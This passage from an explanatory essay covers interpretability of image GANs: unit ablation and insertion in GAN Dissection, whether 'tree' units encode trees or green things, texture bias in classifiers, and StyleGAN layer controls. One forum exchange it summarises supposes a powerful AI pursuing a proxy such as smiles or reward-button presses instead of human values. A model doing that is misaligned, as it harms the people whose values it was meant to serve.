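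The segmentation network could label only 29 true parts, so the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as extra part labels. All 28 kinds of part that matched units in layer 4 are such halves, including the left of a window and the bottom of a sofa. These units may help to place an object or draw one of its edges, but they are weaker evidence of a division into meaningful parts than units for a chair's legs or a person's head would be. In some cases a half does coincide with a real part, as in the conference-room generator, which had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

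Bau and colleagues describe the units from layer 10 onwards as matching local patterns such as materials and shapes. The counts support a shift in that direction, with materials rising from 4% of the matches in layer 4 to 29% in layer 10, but half of the matching units in layer 10 still have object labels. Some of these units may match surface patterns that belong to one object, like the look of a curtain.

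The number of matching units also varies between generators with the same task. Three versions of a bedroom generator had 167, 189 and 226 matching units in layer 4, and their scores on a measure of image realism (lower is better) were 7.60, 6.48 and 4.01. The count also rose as a generator trained. Three models are too few to establish that realism and the number of matching units are correlated, and part of the trend could come from the segmentation network, which makes more errors on distorted pictures. It mislabeled parts of an older GAN's bedrooms as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed such false labels by excluding the units most active in unrealistic pictures.

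### Choosing units by their effect

The second stage of *GAN Dissection*, intervention, tests whether a set of units *U* causes an object to appear. Insertion sets each unit to a constant *k*, its average activation at positions where the object appears. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the picture after insertion and *x<sub>a</sub>* the picture after ablation, the average causal effect of *U* on content *c* is

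$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where the average runs over many pictures and positions. Bau and colleagues divide it by the content's average area in unedited pictures, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

Finding the best set is difficult, because there are about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose 20 units from 512. The researchers instead gave each unit a dial *α<sub>u</sub>* between 0 and 1 and turned all the dials gradually. A partial ablation multiplies the activations by 1 − *α*, and a partial insertion mixes them with the constant:

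$$r_a' = (1-\alpha) \odot r, \qquad r_i' = \alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each unit has its own multiplier. The search then looks for dial settings that have a large effect without turning up more units than necessary:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right)$$

The constant *λ* sets the penalty for turning up the dials. The search starts from the overlap scores, so the unit that best matches doors starts with its dial at 1. It concentrates on positions where the object already appears or would appear if every unit were set to *k*. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 units with the highest dials. They fixed this number to compare objects and generators on equal terms, and it is not an estimate of how many units an object needs.

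The score combines how well a set of units adds an object with how well it removes one, so sets with different abilities can score the same. Suppose one set triples the area of doors when on and leaves it unchanged when off. Its score is 3 − 1 = 2. Another set doubles the area when on and removes every door when off, so its score is also 2 − 0 = 2. A search for a high score may therefore return units that are better at adding an object than at removing it.

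An experiment on visual defects controls for the possibility that setting any 20 units to zero damages a picture. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking through the pictures that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and marked 20 units whose pictures had obvious distortions. They then set these units to zero in 10,000 pictures that strongly activated them. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Setting 20 random units to zero left it at 43.17. In pairwise comparisons with the originals, people found the repaired pictures more realistic 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the pictures with random units zeroed.

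The improvement applies to pictures selected for their defects, so the generator's average output would gain less. The result for random units is more informative for the study of objects, because it shows that a layer of this kind can lose 20 arbitrary units without visible harm. When trees or curtains vanish after an ablation, the choice of units must therefore be responsible.

In *An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN*, Zhou and Yamaguchi find the units most closely related to a particular region or its colour, without using a segmentation network. Ablating those units can remove an object or a texture, or change an object's colour. A successful ablation is thus evidence that the units control something in the region, but establishing what they control takes further tests.

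### Erasing people, chairs and windows

Bau and colleagues ablated units in a generator of conference rooms, using a separate set of 20 units for each of five object types. This erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only shrank and thinned out. They measured each effect over 1,000 random pictures, ablating the same set of units in every picture.

The result for windows depended on the scene. The researchers selected 20 window units separately for each of five generators. The edit removed windows well from conference rooms and less well from churches, kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms, where windows sometimes became smaller or fewer and sometimes turned into paintings. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms.

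Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how far the generator has learned to treat it as optional. Chairs define a conference room, so training on conference rooms would not teach a generator to draw one without them. Building codes require windows in bedrooms, and the training photographs would reflect that. If this is right, a failed ablation is evidence of how closely an object is tied to its scene. Chairs might have no units that control them separately because training never required any, and their presence could depend on the same units that make the room a conference room.

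This explanation came after the results and covers only a few kinds of object. It predicts that objects that appear more often in the training photographs are harder to erase, which researchers could test across dozens of objects. They could also measure how strongly the rest of a scene implies an object without examining the generator's internal units. *Visual Jenga* (2025) takes two objects in a picture, such as a cat and a table, removes each in turn, and uses inpainting, which fills in a missing area, to estimate which object depends more on the other. The explanation would gain support if a similar measure showed that conference rooms imply chairs far more strongly than they imply curtains.

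Trees don't fit this explanation well, because a church does not need them, yet ablating 20 tree units removed only about half of the tree area. The 20-unit limit may be a simpler explanation. More of the trees disappeared when the researchers ablated larger sets, and an object drawn by 60 units could easily still appear after 20 are ablated. The comparison with conference rooms isn't exact, because the units behind the 53.3% figure came from a ranking by overlap, while those for the conference rooms came from the search over dials.

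*Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) shows a room in which a user tried to remove all the chairs by zeroing the units that correlate with them. Distorted shapes like chair legs remained on the floor. These shapes suggest that other units draw the legs and that the edit missed them. If the room simply required chairs, we would expect whole chairs to remain.

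The paintings may be partly a by-product of pixel normalisation, a step in progressive GANs that divides all the activations at a position by their root mean square. Suppose that a window unit and a painting unit enter this step with strengths of 4 and 3. Their root mean square is 3.54, so the painting signal leaves at 0.85. If an experimenter zeroes the window unit, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the painting signal leaves at 1.41, which is two thirds stronger even though the experimenter did not edit the painting unit.

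*Difference-in-Differences* (2020) ablated the 20 units with the strongest effect on paintings in a Progressive GAN. The influence of some other objects rose so much that they appeared where paintings had been. The study then held normalisation at its pre-ablation level and attributed the difference in results to normalisation. On this account, a painting that replaces a window may come from a weak painting signal that was already there and became stronger when the window signal was removed. The replacement does not have to mean that the generator has a rule about what belongs on a wall.

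Normalisation of this kind can't explain every substitution. The 2015 bedroom generator used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit separately, and its windows still turned into doors and mirrors. Whatever their cause, the substitutions are evidence against the window units being a complete component for windows. The scene stays coherent, but the replacement object often keeps the window's size and position.

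### Adding doors to churches

Insertion is a stricter test of a set of units than ablation, because the units must produce an object that would not otherwise appear. Bau and colleagues set the 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to the same values at one position of the 8 by 8 map, varying the position and the picture. The resulting doors differed in orientation, size, material and style to match each building. The edit worked best at positions with bricks or a window. Where a door already existed, the edit could enlarge it.

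The variety of the doors is evidence that the units don't just store a patch of brown panelling, since the same edit would then paste much the same patch everywhere. The units seem to determine that there is a door, while the surrounding activations and the later layers determine what it looks like. But a signal for something vaguer, such as "opening in a wall", would behave similarly, and it would fit the finding that windows are such good places to insert a door.

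The 2020 follow-up repeated the test at every position in 10,000 random pictures and measured how much new door area appeared in each. Bau and colleagues confirmed that doors appear easily on buildings, especially over an existing window, and almost never on trees or in the sky. The door units alone are therefore not enough to produce a door, because the effect also depends on what the rest of the layer represents at that position.

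Bau and colleagues made identical insertions in layer 4 to see where the signal goes when no door appears. They measured how much each later layer's activations changed, relative to that layer's usual activity. The change grew through the layers and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so later layers process the same signal differently depending on its surroundings. The experiment did not identify which units suppress a door in the sky, and the researchers list this as an open question.

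The generator could still be suppressing doors in the sky because it fails to generalise, not because it has learned how doors relate to walls. To tell which, researchers would need to test a combination that is just as unfamiliar but makes sense, such as a door in a type of building missing from the training photographs.

### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues turned these edits into a public program called GANPaint. Each button, such as "door", "brick" or "tree", corresponds to 20 units. Painting over an area with a button turns its units on there, and erasing turns them off. They present the program as evidence that the generator composes scenes from objects it has learned, instead of replaying memorised pictures. This control does count against simple replay, because users can request combinations that no photograph contained, but it doesn't establish that the generator is combining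 objects as people understand them.

The first version edited only generated pictures. *Semantic Photo Manipulation* extended it to real photographs, which is harder because the generator usually can't reproduce a given photograph. Bau and colleagues kept the early layers fixed, including the layer where they edited units, and trained a small network to adjust the activations of the later layers until everything outside the edited area matched the photograph. An edit took up to 30 seconds. People preferred the result to the unadjusted generator's output in about 63% of comparisons, but to Laplacian pyramid blending, a standard way of merging two pictures, in only about 53%.

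When the researchers used the generator to reconstruct photographs of churches, it left out people and vehicles entirely. The model had apparently not learned to draw them well, so it had no units for controlling them. A generator's units depend on its training photographs. For example, generators trained on kitchens have units for stoves, and those trained on conference rooms have units for seats.

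The same units also partly control appearance. Instead of setting a group of units to its average value, the program can copy each unit's average strength from another picture. This changed the shape of domes but not their colour, and trees varied more than domes did. The dome units therefore hold some information about a dome's shape as well as its presence, while its colour seems to come from elsewhere. A component for domes would ideally work this way, although the evidence is limited to a few examples.

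### What the 2020 follow-up changed

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* kept the general method but simplified several steps. Bau and colleagues gave each unit one threshold for all contents, marking the 1% of positions where the unit was most active. They accepted matches with an overlap above 0.04, which is a much stricter test than the 0.05 cutoff despite the lower number. With only 1% of positions marked, an unrelated unit's expected overlap can't exceed 0.01, however large the content is.

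Fewer units passed the later threshold. In a kitchen generator, layer 5 had the widest range of matched objects and parts. Of its 512 units, 19 matched objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. Together these make up 13% of the layer, compared with 48% of the living-room layer under the earlier rule. The scenes and layers differ, so the change in threshold may not explain the whole gap. Object matches are still most common in the middle of the generator, whereas in an image classifier that the researchers analysed in the same way, they are most common at the end.

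A single unit can be a fair indicator of an object without being necessary for it. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator matched parts of windows, and its peak activation predicted whether a picture would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But some pictures had large windows even though the unit was not active at all. Bau and colleagues infer that other units can also produce windows. This is a reason to test units in groups.

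Others later cited units like the tree units as evidence that networks learn natural concepts. The original researchers noticed that when trees disappeared, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. They argue that the generator had computed parts of the building that it never showed, and hence that it models the scene as more than a flat pattern of pixels. The revealed walls are good evidence of coherence, since the edit does not leave a hole. They are weaker evidence of hidden computation, because layer 4 is early and the ten or so layers after it could have extended the visible wall into the gap once the tree signal was gone, as an inpainting program would. Testing whether the hidden window can be read from the activations before the tree is removed would help distinguish these explanations.

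The evidence for specificity is mostly visual. The buildings look unchanged in the example pictures, and the researchers describe these results as qualitative. A change in the lighting or in the species of the remaining trees would not affect the measured area of trees.

The follow-up also included a more demanding test, though on the classifier rather than a generator. Ablating the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, out of 512 in the layer, cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Ablating the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy on ski resorts only to 77.7%, so the 20 units were nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts as well as necessary.

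*GAN Dissection* defines an explicit encoding as a set of units that an object mainly depends on, with the object insensitive to the layer's other units. The ablations in generators tested only the first condition. Testing the second would mean changing the other 492 units in the church generator's layer, perhaps by copying them from another picture, and checking whether the trees stay where they were.

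## Whether the tree units represent trees or green things

John Wentworth's forum post *Alignment By Default* (2020) cited the tree units as evidence that neural networks learn some of the same concepts as people. Donald Hobson objected in the comments that the units might represent green things rather than trees.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts by imagining a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It can predict whatever the trees will do, so it contains all the facts about them, but none of its variables stands for a tree. Finding the trees would take a complicated rule for grouping molecules. Wentworth calls such a rule an embedding and concludes that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a simple embedding.

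Several kinds of neural network seem to represent "tree" in a simple way, such as the activation of one unit or a direction among a few units. Wentworth gives the example of ablating the tree units in a GAN. He doubts that this simple representation comes from a peculiarity of any one design, because the networks differ in architecture and training data.

His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The summary should stay much the same whatever counts as far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't matter to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out their effects. A network with limited capacity can save some of it by passing on only the summary, which is why many different networks should learn to compute it.

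Wentworth mainly wanted to know whether networks might encode human values as simply as trees. If they did, an AI system might learn to pursue those values with little special effort. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of networks trained to predict would have a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training on data about what people want would produce a system aligned with those values. He put the chance of this whole route working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. None of these rough estimates is the probability that the tree units represent trees.

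The church generator fits the argument imperfectly. It learned to fool a discriminator, which is only indirectly a form of prediction. It also uses more than one unit to encode trees, since ablating 20 units removed only about half the tree area.

One commenter offered a competing explanation, arguing that the patterns a network learns depend on its built-in biases as well as on the world. These biases include one towards patterns that recur and stay in one place, as foliage does. A convolutional network could therefore have a unit for foliage without having one for trees.

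The theory also does not clearly favour "tree" over "green" in photographs. If one tree is in full leaf, the other trees probably are too, and the lawn is probably green. A signal for summer greenery would therefore also carry information relevant to distant parts of the picture.

### Hobson's objection

Hobson noticed that the grass looked brown in the picture with most of the trees removed. He concluded that the network recognised trees, "or at least green things". He was more worried about features that coincide in training, as human values might with smiles or presses of a reward button. A powerful system that pursued the wrong feature could do great harm.

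Wentworth replied that the pictures came from an adversarial network, so if the generator represented trees only as "green things", the discriminator should be able to exploit the mistake. Hobson agreed that a generator of good pictures must contain the concept "tree" somewhere, but thought it might be there in a complicated and indirect form. He asked whether the node the researchers had selected encoded "tree" or "green thing". Wentworth conceded that the embedding might plausibly not be simple.

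Hobson was wrong to speak of a single node, because the researchers ablated sets of units. But a set can encode greenness as easily as one unit can. The brown grass is weak evidence that these units encode greenness, because it comes from one picture and the grass may have been brownish before the edit. Any change in the grass could also be a side effect of normalisation.

Another exchange in the same thread contains a better argument for a real tree concept. The commenter avturchin suggested that a network might represent trees as a "green mass". Wentworth answered that such a network would either need separate models for autumn and winter trees, which would be less efficient, or make worse predictions in those seasons. It also could not apply facts about green trees to bare ones.

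This is a reason for a network to use one shared feature for all trees. Its strength depends on how many bare trees the training photographs contain and how much those trees have in common with leafy ones. A layer with 512 units may have room for separate summer and winter features.

Another commenter thought the network did understand trees, but only visually. On this view, "tree" may be a natural abstraction for images but not for sounds or the positions of atoms. Wentworth replied that information that survives over a distance usually travels by many channels, which is why noise doesn't wipe it out. An image generator needs only a visual concept of a tree.

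### What a discriminator can enforce

The discriminator receives only finished pictures. Suppose a generator has one unit for green foliage, another for bare branches and a third for lawns, and its later layers combine them correctly. It would draw good trees in every season, leaving no mistakes for the discriminator to detect, even though no single unit represents "tree". Wentworth's reply therefore applies to the generator as a whole and does not resolve Hobson's doubt about particular units.

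Even the constraint on the whole generator is loose, because a discriminator penalises only the errors it can detect. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) mentions that BigGAN, although trained against a discriminator, produced images with surplus legs, including elephants with eight. The church generator similarly failed to learn to draw people, although a discriminator could in principle have used their absence to tell generated images from real ones.

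A discriminator can still affect what the units match. Bau and colleagues compared a basic Progressive GAN with a version whose discriminator also received a measure of how much the pictures in a batch varied. Units in the second version matched over 40% more different objects, parts and materials. This supports the idea that the discriminator encourages recognisable units, but it doesn't show whether a unit represents "tree" or "green", because a unit for either could have matched the label "tree".

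### Published results that bear on the question

In the examples published by Bau and colleagues, walls and windows appeared where trees had been when the tree units were switched off. If the units carried only the colour green, the trees should have stayed and turned brown or grey, so the examples are strong evidence against a pure colour signal. They are compatible with a signal for green foliage or leafy texture, since later layers that received no such signal might not draw a tree at all.

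Inserting trees gives similar evidence. As with doors, the same set of units produced different trees to suit different surroundings, and one unit in layer 4 marked trees that looked different from one another. But trees can differ in size, species and lighting and still all be green, so this variety doesn't rule out that the units represent green things.

A unit labelled "tree" might represent green things instead. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network that had labels for objects, parts and materials but none for colours, so "tree" would have been one of the closest labels available for a unit that represented green. The 2020 follow-up added 11 colour names, but Bau and colleagues chose the 20 tree units by ranking all the units on their overlap with trees, whether or not a unit overlapped more with something else.

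Comparing each unit's overlap with "tree" and with "green" would not settle the matter either. Suppose that green covers 10% of all pixels, that trees cover 8%, and that a unit responds only to green. The 1% of positions that the 2020 method marks for this unit are then all green, so its overlap with green is 1/10, or 0.10. If a fraction *p* of the marked area lies on trees, its overlap with trees is

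$$\frac{p}{8 + 1 - p}$$

This exceeds 0.10 when *p* is above about 0.82. If the deepest greens in the pictures are mostly foliage, a perfect detector of green could easily reach that level, and "tree" would score highest in the comparison.

### A judge that may rely on texture

These measurements depend on the segmentation network that labels pixels as "tree". If that network relies on leafy texture, the measurements can't rule out that a "tree" unit represents only leafy texture. Such a unit would match the label "tree" almost perfectly, and ablating it would reduce the measured tree area even if trunks and branches remained. Bare trees might not be labeled as trees at all.

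Research on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that the tree units represent trees. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture suggested different answers. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

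The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as car, bird and bottle. They kept only photographs that four networks all classified correctly, so that a later wrong answer could not simply be due to an unfamiliar object. They then made 1,280 combinations using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

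The score, called shape bias, is

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that matched the picture's shape and those that matched its texture. People scored 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

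Geirhos and colleagues traced much of the bias to the training pictures. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made local texture a poor guide to the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 81%. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10% of the time when trained and tested on the repainted ones. Training on ordinary photographs therefore does little to make a network learn the shapes of whole objects.

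*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks such as ResNet-50 still score low on this test, typically favouring texture on 70–80% of trials. It also tested pictures in which the conflicting texture covered the object but not the background. This raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised scores on the original test. Part of the apparent texture bias may therefore come from the background.

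The "texture" in these pictures also preserves colour, contours and parts of silhouettes, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out. One picture combines the shape of an aeroplane with a clock texture. The textures of man-made objects often consisted of many copies of the object, so a network that answers "clock" may be recognising small clock shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives more examples in which the supposed texture cue depends on shape information.

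A weakness of the formula is that it ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A network that identifies 10 shapes and 10 textures in 1,280 pictures scores 50%, the same as one that identifies 600 of each.

Texture bias also isn't inevitable. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks rely on shape when their training imitates how human vision develops. A newer network may therefore identify trees more reliably than an older one, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not show that it does.

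These results are all about classifiers, and segmentation may be different because it requires a network to trace outlines. In the 2020 study, the segmentation network's labels overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 54.2% for materials and 23.4% for objects. This gap doesn't prove that the network relies on texture, because it had to distinguish only 25 materials but 335 kinds of object. Researchers could test whether it does by giving it photographs of bare trees, walls covered in ivy, and tree outlines filled with brick.

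### Shape and texture as separate controls

Sauer and Geiger built a generator that can produce such mismatched pictures in large numbers. Three networks separately draw an object's outline *m*, its texture *f* and the background *b*. A fixed formula combines them:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

The mask *m* is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, so the picture shows the texture inside the outline and the background outside it. All three networks receive the same random vector and category during training, and they are trained together to reproduce a picture generated by BigGAN. Afterwards, a user can give each network a different category to produce, for example, a triumphal arch with elephant skin in front of a viaduct. With a thousand categories, there are a billion combinations.

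Reproducing pictures was not enough to make the three networks specialise, so Sauer and Geiger added a separate loss for each. The shape loss pushes every value of the mask towards 0 or 1. The texture loss trains the texture network to produce an image similar to a grid of patches taken from inside the object, so the object's surface gradually fills the whole frame. The background loss penalises anything that stands out, so the object shrinks and disappears while the background network fills in the space it leaves.

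Removing either the texture loss or the background loss improved the pictures but left one network drawing nearly everything, which bears on Wentworth's reply. The full model had an Inception Score of 130.2, where a higher score means better picture quality. Without the texture loss, the score rose to 198.4, close to BigGAN's 202.9, but the mask covered about 90% of the picture on average. Without the background loss, the score was 195.6 and the mask covered about 10%. In this model, the pressure for good pictures therefore worked against separating texture from background.

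Sauer and Geiger used their pictures to train classifiers, and one of their tests closely resembles the problem of green trees. In a set of handwritten digits, the colours of each digit and its background indicated which digit it was. A classifier trained on this set scored 100% on the training pictures. It had learned the colours and ignored the shapes, so it scored 10.3% when the colours were random, where guessing would give 10%.

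Adding pictures from an ordinary GAN raised the score only to 10.8%, because colour and digit were still linked in those pictures. Adding pictures without that link raised it to 89.0%.

The method also worked on ImageNet photographs, though less completely. A classifier trained to classify images by outline had a shape bias of 54.8%, compared with 21.4% for a standard network. One trained to classify them by texture scored 16.7%.

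The designers built separate controls into this generator, so it is not evidence that ordinary generators have them. Its shapes are only outlines, and its textures keep some local structure, such as the position of an eye. The method assumes one main object per picture, and the "texture" for a bird high in the sky may be mostly sky. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), criticises the method as computationally demanding and hard to generalise because it relies on BigGAN. Sauer and Geiger trained their model in 12 hours on a single graphics card, but only because they started with BigGAN's trained weights.

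### A test for the church generator

The same approach could settle whether the tree units represent trees or green things. Researchers would first search the church generator's output for pictures of trees that aren't green and green things that aren't trees. Autumn trees, bare trees and green copper domes are all plausible near churches. People, rather than the segmentation network, should label these pictures. The researchers would then ablate the original 20 units and compare the results with the predictions of each account.

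| If the units represent | Bare tree | Autumn tree | Green copper dome | Lawn | Ivy on a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | disappears | disappears | no change | no change | no change |
| The colour green | no change | no change | loses its colour | loses its colour | loses its colour |
| Leafy texture | no change | loses its leaves | no change | no change | disappears |
| Plants in general | disappears | disappears | no change | disappears | disappears |

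If ablating the units turned a green lawn brown, that would be evidence against the units controlling only trees, as Hobson suspected. That alone would not show that they represent green, because ablating units for plants in general might also damage a lawn if the ablation was only partly effective. The copper dome can be used to distinguish between these two explanations, because ablation should change it only if the units represent green.

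Researchers could run a second test by turning on the tree units between two bare trees in a winter scene. This should add another bare tree if the units represent trees in general, or a tree in full leaf if they represent green foliage. They could also repeat the ablations one unit at a time, in case some of the 20 units represent greenness and others represent trees.

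## Layout, objects and surface appearance across the layers of a GAN

The tree units belong to a single layer of a single generator. Other layers may have different functions, so whether "tree" or "green" is the better label could depend on the layer's depth. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which lets an experimenter control each layer separately.

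### A style for every layer

A Progressive GAN receives its random vector once, at the first layer. StyleGAN instead starts every picture from the same learned array of 4 by 4 positions and 512 units. A small network turns the random vector *z* into a code *w* of 512 numbers, and each layer converts *w* into a style, which consists of a scale *y<sub>s</sub>* and a bias *y<sub>b</sub>* for every unit. The layer applies them to unit *i* as follows:

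$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's map, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation over all positions. A larger scale increases the unit's effect on the next convolution. The next layer then normalises its own maps, which erases their means and standard deviations, so each style directly controls only one convolution. But normalisation preserves the pattern within a map, so an early style can set the pose of a head for all later layers.

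The face generator has 18 layers, two at each grid size from 4 by 4 to 1,024 by 1,024. Style mixing gives some layers the code of picture A and the others the code of picture B. When the coarse layers (4 by 4 and 8 by 8) used B's code, the result had B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and spectacles, but A's colours and finer facial features. The middle layers (16 by 16 and 32 by 32) carried over B's smaller facial features and whether B's eyes were open. The fine layers, from 64 by 64 upwards, mainly carried over B's colour scheme and smallest details.

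Karras and colleagues encouraged this separation during training with a method they call mixing regularisation. They generated a share of the training pictures from two codes, switching between them at a random layer, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring styles matching. Without this method, combining two codes worsened the realism score, FID, from 4.42 to 8.22. With it applied to 90% of training pictures, FID rose only from 4.40 to 5.11.

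### Testing each layer of a scene generator

"Coarse" and "fine" describe the size of a grid. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) trained a 14-layer StyleGAN on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms to test what these terms mean for the content of a scene.

The researchers generated 500,000 pictures and used existing classifiers to score them for four kinds of content. Layout meant the horizontal position of the line where two walls meet, and objects meant the scene category, such as bedroom or living room. Attributes included indoor lighting and wood, and the colour scheme came from a histogram of hues. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of the 2,000 highest-scoring pictures from those of the 2,000 lowest-scoring ones. The direction *n<sub>i</sub>* perpendicular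 to the classifier's boundary was the candidate control for that concept.

In a bedroom generator, even the worst such classifier, for "railroad", was 72.3% accurate, so accuracy alone could not single out the real controls. Yang and colleagues therefore pushed 1,000 new codes along each direction and scored the pictures again:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(F_i(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z^k)),\, 0\right)$$

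*F<sub>i</sub>* is the score for concept *i*, *K* is the number of codes and *λ* is the size of the push. To test one layer, they pushed only that layer's style. They also asked 20 people per concept which of four groups of layers was best for editing that concept. Random guessing would give each group 25% of the votes.

| Content | Layers with the strongest effect | Grid size | People who chose those layers |
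|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 1–2 | 4 by 4 | 95% |
| Objects | 3–6 | 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 | 90% |
| Attributes | 7–12 | 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 13–14 | 256 by 256 | 75% |

The human judgements matter because the formula counts only increases in a score. If a push raises the score by 0.2 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, it gives no control over the concept, but Δ*s* is still 0.1. A layer that merely disturbs the picture can therefore have a positive Δ*s*.

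When the researchers pushed the first two layers along the direction for layout, objects, lighting or colour, only the layout changed, so the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of direction. Pushing all the layers along the indoor-lighting direction changed the furniture as well as the light, while pushing only the attribute layers changed just the light.

The result for objects concerns whole scene categories, so it doesn't show that any layer has a component for "bed". Yang and colleagues tracked each pixel as 500 living rooms turned into bedrooms. Floors and ceilings mostly stayed, a lamp stayed in place, and sofas turned into beds and pillows. One reading is that the early layers determine that something large stands against the wall, and the middle layers determine what it is.

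### Principal components at chosen layers

Yang and colleagues needed a classifier for every concept they looked for. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) searched without labels in *GANSpace*. They sampled many codes *w* and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the codes vary most. A person then looks at how each direction changes the image and names it.

Many of these directions changed several attributes at once, but restricting them to certain layers reduced the unwanted changes. In a face generator, the second component turned the head and also changed how masculine or feminine the face looked. Applying it only to the first three layers still turned the head, with less effect on other attributes. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, and leaving out the first five layers changed the lighting with less effect on the other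 two.

In all the generators that Härkönen and colleagues studied, only about the first 20 components changed viewpoint or large-scale geometry. When they fixed the first eight coordinates in a cat generator and randomised the other 504, the cats kept roughly the same pose while their appearance and background varied. Fixing eight random directions instead did not separate pose from appearance, so the separation depends on which directions are fixed.

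Some attributes remained entangled even when edits were limited to chosen layers. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertisers photograph sports cars there. In BigGAN, a direction that makes pictures bluer might produce winter in some kinds of scene and night in others, so someone who had looked only at the winter scenes could easily have named it "winter". *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) gives the entanglement of GANSpace directions as a reason for using controls from diffusion models instead.

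### Single style channels

A change to *w* alters the styles of many units at once. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied style channels, the smallest controls in StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. Each channel is a single number that scales one unit. The face generator has 6,048 of them, plus 3,040 in side layers that convert activations into colours.

The researchers trained predictors of 31 facial attributes, such as smiling and grey hair, on each kind of code. Disentanglement is high if each number in the code helps predict at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. Each measure has a maximum of 1.

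| | Random vector *z* | Code *w* | Style channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In a separate comparison, style channels also scored higher on disentanglement than codes with a different *w* for each layer (0.63 versus 0.54). Part of the gain therefore comes from controlling single units instead of whole layers. The scores for all the codes are probably too high, because Wu and colleagues kept only the 2% of faces at each extreme of an attribute and so left out ambiguous cases.

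These scores measure prediction, so the researchers also calculated how strongly each channel affects each part of a picture and compared the result with the picture's segmentation. In the face generator, 1,871 channels (31%) consistently affected one kind of region, such as hair or clothes. In a bedroom generator, only 421 of 5,376 (8%) did, so results from portraits may not carry over to scenes. Most of these channels were in the middle layers, with hardly any in the early or late ones.

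Wu and colleagues found single-channel controls for 16 of 26 facial attributes. The other ten, such as youth and high cheekbones, were entangled with other attributes. The controls for glasses were in layers with an 8 by 8 grid, the one for smiling at 16 by 16, the one for black or blond hair at 64 by 64, and the one for lipstick at 128 by 128. This is much the same order as in the scene generator. One channel ranked highest for both black and blond hair, which suggests that it controls how light the hair is.

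To measure specificity, the researchers edited one attribute and recorded how much the scores for all the others changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel changed the other attributes less than following a GANSpace direction did. GANSpace's grey-hair edit, for example, also aged the face. But the classifiers that produced the scores were also entangled, and the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man.

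### Directions that people named

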